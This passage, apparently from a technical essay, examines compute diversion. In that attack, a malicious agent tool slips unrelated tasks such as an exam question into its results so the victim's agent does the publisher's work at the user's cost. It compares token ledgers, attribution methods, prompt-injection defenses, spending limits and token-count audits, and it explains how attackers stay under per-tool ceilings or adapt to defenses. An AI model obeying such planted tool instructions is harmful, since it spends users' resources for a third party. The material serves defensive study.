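4. The tokens used, with separate counts for new input, cached input and output.
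5. A signature from whoever can vouch for each part.

No single party can vouch for a whole entry. The server can sign the result it sent, the host can sign the list of items it put into the context, and the model's provider can sign the token count and a hash of the input it received. If only the user's host signed, the record would still help the user find a wasteful tool, but the publisher could claim that the user had invented the result.

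The record needs only a hash and a length for each item to keep the accounts, and the user could reveal the full text in a dispute. But a model judge can't read a hash, so an organization that also wants to review its logs has to store the text somewhere.

Parts of a system for tracing and limiting each tool's spending already exist. Microsoft describes a system, TokenOps, that records each of an agent's calls in a ledger for the run and applies a spending policy. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) uses Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, in which an extension receives each tool call before the host sends it and can block it. A ledger could check a tool's budget at the same point. Developers may have to add that check themselves, because *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't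 authorize each call by default.

### A ledger for six model calls

In the earlier meeting request, an agent looks up a calendar, Slack messages, emails and documents, and its first five model calls use 30,000 input tokens. Suppose the agent uses the fifth call to send its notes to a formatting tool before answering, and the tool's reply leads to a sixth call of 9,000 tokens. The ledger below assigns each call to the tool that replied just before it. The caching column again assumes that repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price.

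| Model call | Tool that replied just before | Input tokens | Cost with caching, in ordinary tokens | Above a ceiling of 5,000 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (the user's request) | 4,000 | 4,000 | n/a |
| 2 | Calendar | 5,000 | 1,400 | No |
| 3 | Slack | 6,000 | 1,500 | Yes |
| 4 | Email | 7,000 | 1,600 | Yes |
| 5 | Documents | 8,000 | 1,700 | Yes |
| 6 | Formatting | 9,000 | 1,800 | Yes |
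| Total | | 39,000 | 12,000 | |

The sixth row could be the same whether or not the formatting tool is honest. An honest tool returns the table, and the agent uses the sixth call to write its answer. A diverting tool returns an unrelated question, so the agent answers that in the sixth call and needs a seventh to read the table. The seventh call would take 10,000 tokens if the context grows at the same rate. The ledger would then attribute 19,000 tokens to the formatting tool, compared with 9,000 in an honest run.

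A ceiling of 5,000 tokens per tool is low enough to stop the formatting tool in both cases, but the run would end earlier, at the third call, when Slack exceeds it. Email and documents would exceed it too, and only the calendar, at exactly 5,000, would pass. Each of these benign tools added just 1,000 tokens, and the rest was context that had built up before the tool replied. Under this rule, any tool that an agent calls late in a long conversation appears to use many tokens.

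The host could instead charge each tool only for its own text, every time the model reads it. Over six calls, it would charge the calendar 5,000 tokens, Slack 4,000, email 3,000, documents 2,000 and the formatting tool 1,000. The other 24,000 tokens come from the instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request. The ceiling would not stop any tool at this point. If the formatting tool then diverted the agent into a seventh call, its charge would rise to only 3,000 tokens, while the calendar's would rise to 6,000. The ceiling would then stop the calendar, even though the formatting tool caused the extra call.

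Caching changes the outcome again. If the ceiling applied to the cost in the fourth column, every honest tool would pass easily, but so would the diverting tool, at 3,700.

A host using this ceiling would miss much of the diverted work, even if it could isolate that work. Zhang and colleagues report the average number of tokens used per diversion for 49 combinations of set-up, user task and tool category, and in 20 of them the average was below 5,000.

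A limit on calls suits the formatting tool better. If the agent could call it only once per run, it would have no second call in which to pass back the diverted answer. The user would still pay for the sixth model call, but the publisher would get nothing, and the user would notice that the table was missing. The limit would also block a legitimate formatting tool if the user had two lists to format or the agent had to retry after a mistake in its first call. For a search tool, nobody can say in advance how many calls a task should take.

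### Why the last tool may not be the cause

Attributing a model call to the latest tool result is easy, but it is only a guess about the cause, since each step depends on the model's whole context. Suppose the calendar entry mentions an agenda, and the agent looks for it only after reading Slack and the emails. The ledger would link the search to the email tool, although the calendar entry prompted it. An instruction planted in the calendar entry could also take effect several steps later.

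Sometimes any one of several results is enough to prompt the same action. If a Slack message and an email both mention the agenda, the agent would probably look for it even if one of them were missing. A test that removed one result at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered.

The Shapley value, a standard method from game theory, divides responsibility in such cases by averaging the effect of each item over every combination of the others. The sixth call has five tool results in its context, which makes 2⁵ = 32 combinations. These combinations average 6,500 tokens each, so the host would have to process 208,000 input tokens to explain a call of 9,000. It might have to run each combination several times, because a model can respond differently to the same input.

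An estimate based on the model's internals may take less computation. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces a bad tool call to the poisoned tool description behind it using attention, the values inside the model that indicate how strongly it draws on each part of the context as it writes. *MindGuard* reports 95–100% accuracy, in under a second and without extra tokens. The method needs access to the attention values, which commercial providers normally don't share. It was built for poisoned descriptions, so its accuracy on tasks that arrive in a tool's result is unknown.

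*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a permission system can correctly permit each call even though the evidence behind the task has become outdated or lost its provenance. It proposes a further check that reviews the task as a whole, can veto it, and stores a record of each decision. Such a check could require a reason for a formatting tool's second call, although something would still have to judge that reason.

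### Data labels, second runs and fixed plans

A host may not need to know exactly what caused each step if it can stop tool results from adding steps. Several defenses against prompt injection work toward this. None of the three below appears to have a published test against compute diversion, so their effect on it has to be inferred from how they operate.

To track where data comes from, the host labels each piece of text with its source and adds the same label to anything the model writes after reading it. The host then uses rules in ordinary code to limit what labeled text may influence. But the labels accumulate. After lookups on four servers, everything the model writes carries all four labels, and a strict rule would block nearly every further step.

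*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by keeping untrusted results out of the main model's context. The host stores a result under a name, and the model uses that name without reading the text. They found that their system, Fides, completed a broad range of tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of agents under prompt injection, while guaranteeing that its rules held.

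This would work well for the formatting tool, because the host can insert the finished table into the answer without the main model reading it. If the tool returned an exam question instead, the user would see the question unanswered. This approach would work less well for a search tool, because some model has to read the search results to use them.

The most direct way to measure a tool result's influence is to repeat the step without it and compare. MELON, a defense by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), instead repeats the step with the tool results but replaces the user's request with a neutral instruction. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user, so MELON treats it as an attack.

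When MELON's developers tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded. That figure understates the risk from attackers who adapt to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tuned their attacks to 12 published defenses, including MELON, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

MELON could plausibly detect the diverted question, because the agent would send its answer to the formatting tool whether or not it knew what the user wanted. But the model has already answered by the time MELON compares the two calls, so the check would keep the answer from the publisher without saving the user the tokens. It would also roughly double the number of model calls, which would add as many as 39,000 input tokens to the honest six-call run to prevent a loss of about 10,000. An honest tool that asks the agent to call again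 for the next page of results might set off false alarms.

**Fixing the plan in advance.** *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that uses two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. The other reads the untrusted results and extracts items such as a date or an email address, but it cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against a set of rules.

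CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defense. In the median case, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

This gives the strongest protection of the three against diversion. The program would call the formatting tool once, and nothing in the tool's reply could add a second call. The model that reads results might still waste tokens on a planted question, but its answer would reach the publisher only if the program later sent it to the same server. A tool could still amplify costs wherever the program repeats a step for every item in a list. For example, a malicious calendar tool could return 1,000 fake meetings.

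The overhead is hard to justify if diversion is the only concern. At the median overhead, the six-call run would use about 71,000 extra input tokens, roughly as many as seven diversions of 10,000 tokens each. An organization that also wants to protect its email and files from prompt injection could justify this more easily.

*Authority Is Not a String* describes a simpler system, CapScope, which also makes its main decision early. It sets a ceiling on what the agent and its sub-agents may read, write and run during a task, before any of them has read text from the code repository or a tool's output. A host could add a maximum number of calls per tool to the same ceiling, and a planted question would arrive too late to change it.

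### Permissions and tool inputs

Two other recent systems restrict what agents can do with tools, but neither would do much against diversion.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) automates the principle of least privilege for agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. These services use OAuth, a protocol that divides access into scopes, such as permission to read mail. MiniScope groups the available tool calls by scope and treats a scope that allows more calls as broader and more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers it and asks the user to approve any that have not been granted. It then checks each call and keeps the user's credentials away from the agent.

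Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic requests for ten real applications and found that it added 1–6% to the running time. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time and open ones 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the rate at which users had to confirm permissions ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost model to pick among the remaining options, and that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best answer is unique.

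Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope does not directly prevent an attack that misleads the model into making extra calls within the same scope. The diverting formatting tool misleads the model in this way, so MiniScope would not refuse the extra calls.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that least privilege should apply at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether a step needs the tool, what inputs the tool receives, how much of its output the model reads, and what authority a sub-agent gets. A limit on output would restrict a long result but not a short one, such as an exam question, and none of these levels limits how many model calls may follow a result. The paper adds that researchers should judge such systems by false denials and the burden on users as well as by attacks prevented. The same criteria should apply to a per-tool budget.

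*AEGIS* (Priya, Taylor and Araujo, 2026) addresses resource abuse in the other direction, by protecting an MCP server from an agent that asks for too much, for example thousands of images or a search radius of hundreds of miles. A language model reads the tool definitions and finds the inputs that control quantity, duration or quality. It gives them standard names, so an administrator can write one rule for inputs that different publishers call "limit", "count" or "maxResults". AEGIS then tests each server under load to find the highest safe value, and a gateway between agents and servers applies the limit.

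Priya and colleagues labeled 937 tools from 56 servers by hand and found that 441 had inputs that could lead to excessive use. The model missed about 14% of these. In a separate test, 200 simulated users simultaneously asked an image server for 1,000 pictures each. Only four requests succeeded without AEGIS, while all 200 succeeded with AEGIS and a limit of ten pictures.

Priya and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the gateway rejects requests above the limit, so it is unclear what the 200 successful users received. They also report an average processor load higher than the maximum, which is impossible. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept, and the results don't support a stronger claim.

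AEGIS checks what the agent sends to a tool, not the tool's response, which is where a diverted task arrives. A limit on input length could still help against cost amplification. The tools that Zhou and colleagues built made agents write very long lists into each call, and a gateway could reject such calls. The limit would miss a diverted task such as answering an exam question, because the answer would be too short.

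### Spending limits

The simplest defense is to stop a run once it has used too much computation. SC Media reports that the security company Forcepoint simulated this with a research agent that consulted a poisoned source, which kept suggesting further topics to investigate. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With three limits in place, it made one call at a simulated cost of $0.02. The limits were a call budget, a cap on how many levels of subtopics the agent could follow, and a "circuit breaker" that halts a run when tasks multiply too fast.

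These figures depend heavily on how Forcepoint set up the demonstration. It fixed the price at $0.02 a call and stopped the unlimited agent at 500 calls, so the $10 total follows from those two settings. The source was a simulated lookup, not a live website. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the demonstration, told SC Media that the cost could be orders of magnitude higher without the cap, but Forcepoint had not yet seen this scenario in real use. The limits held the protected agent to a single call when the source was poisoned, but they might also stop a legitimate research task that has many subtopics.

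Forcepoint took the scenario from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. In its 2026 list for applications built on language models, OWASP ranks "unbounded consumption" sixth, up from tenth in 2025. The category covers applications that lack proper controls on the resources they use. OWASP warns that the cost of a single turn can rise from about $0.001 at the start of a conversation to $0.50 by turn 100 as context accumulates, even though each request stays within its limit. If the cost rose by the same amount each turn, the 100 turns would cost about $25 in total.

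Companies already sell tools that limit agents' token use. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a product from the startup Portal26 that lets administrators set token budgets for an agent, a workflow or a whole organization. It slows agents that approach their budget and can pause or shut down those that exceed it. Microsoft's TokenOps first tries to keep a run going, for example by switching to a cheaper model or shortening the prompt. It halts the run only as a last resort, because halting a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the system should prevent. By default, it checks a local copy of the token count and corrects that copy just after each call. This is fast, but agents that share a budget could briefly exceed it.

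Such limits work well against large losses. A limit of $1,000 a day on METR's stolen key would have reduced the three-week loss from about $600,000 to about $21,000. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a ceiling of 5,000 output tokens would have cut the average loss by over 90% without affecting a typical honest request.

LeechHijack is different because each diversion is small. Zhang and colleagues limited their agents to 20 tool calls per task, and the attack still worked. A limit has to allow for the longest legitimate task, so a malicious tool can use whatever an ordinary task leaves unused. In the local DeepSeek agent, legitimate browser tasks from GAIA used 161,374 tokens on average and file tasks used 77,610. A single limit set at the browser average would cut off many legitimate browser tasks but still leave room for seven diversions in an average file task.

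A per-user limit also does little to reduce the publisher's total gain, because the publisher can spread the work over many users. Zhang and colleagues add that the publisher could make up for the lower accuracy of diverted work by sending the same question to several victims and comparing the answers.

A ledger may therefore be more useful for choosing which runs to inspect than for stopping them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are diverted, and the host selects every run in which the agent called a formatting tool more than once. If this selects all the diverted runs and 5% of the honest ones, a model judge has to read 595 logs instead of 10,000. At the best rates Zhang and colleagues measured, the judge would flag 96 diverted runs and about 24 honest ones. Four out of five flags would be correct, compared with one in six when the judge reads every log. The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation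 assumes that honest runs with repeated calls are no harder to judge than others.

In a blog post that SC Media quotes, Singh warns that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work, so an organization must decide who is responsible for noticing the problem in its spending records.

### Checking the provider's token count

The ledger takes its token counts from the model's provider, which also charges for those tokens. A user who suspects a tool of wasting tokens therefore relies on the provider to count them honestly. Overcounting by the provider is a separate problem from diversion, because it can inflate the bill even when the tool wastes no tokens.

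The host can recount the tokens it sent and received if the provider publishes its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Even then, the output count may be uncertain. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that a model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens. A word might be one token or two, and a user who sees only the word can't tell which the model generated. A provider that charges by the token therefore has a reason to report the longer sequence. The paper proposes charging by the character instead, since a user can count characters.

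*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), by members of the same group, describes how an outside auditor could detect such overcharging. The auditor repeatedly queries the model and tracks a running statistic of how far the reported token counts differ from what an honest provider would report. In the experiments, the auditor detected a dishonest provider after fewer than about 70 outputs, with a less than 5% chance of falsely accusing an honest one.

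Reasoning models are harder to audit because they write long passages of working before they answer, and providers often bill for this text without showing it. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider compute a fingerprint of every hidden token and combine the fingerprints into one hash, which commits the provider to a token count. An auditor can then ask to check a few of the fingerprints at random. Because a provider could also pad the hidden text with irrelevant words, a second test compares samples of the text with the final answer. The method detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases, but it works only if the provider cooperates.

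None of these audits can show who benefited from a call. If a formatting tool slips an exam question into a result, the provider can still count the 9,000 tokens of the sixth call and bill the user correctly. The user learns more by comparing the provider's list of calls with the host's ledger. Calls that appear only on the provider's list suggest a stolen key, as in METR's case. If a call appears on both with different token counts, the user can raise the discrepancy with the provider. But a diverted call appears on both with the same count, because the user's host made it.
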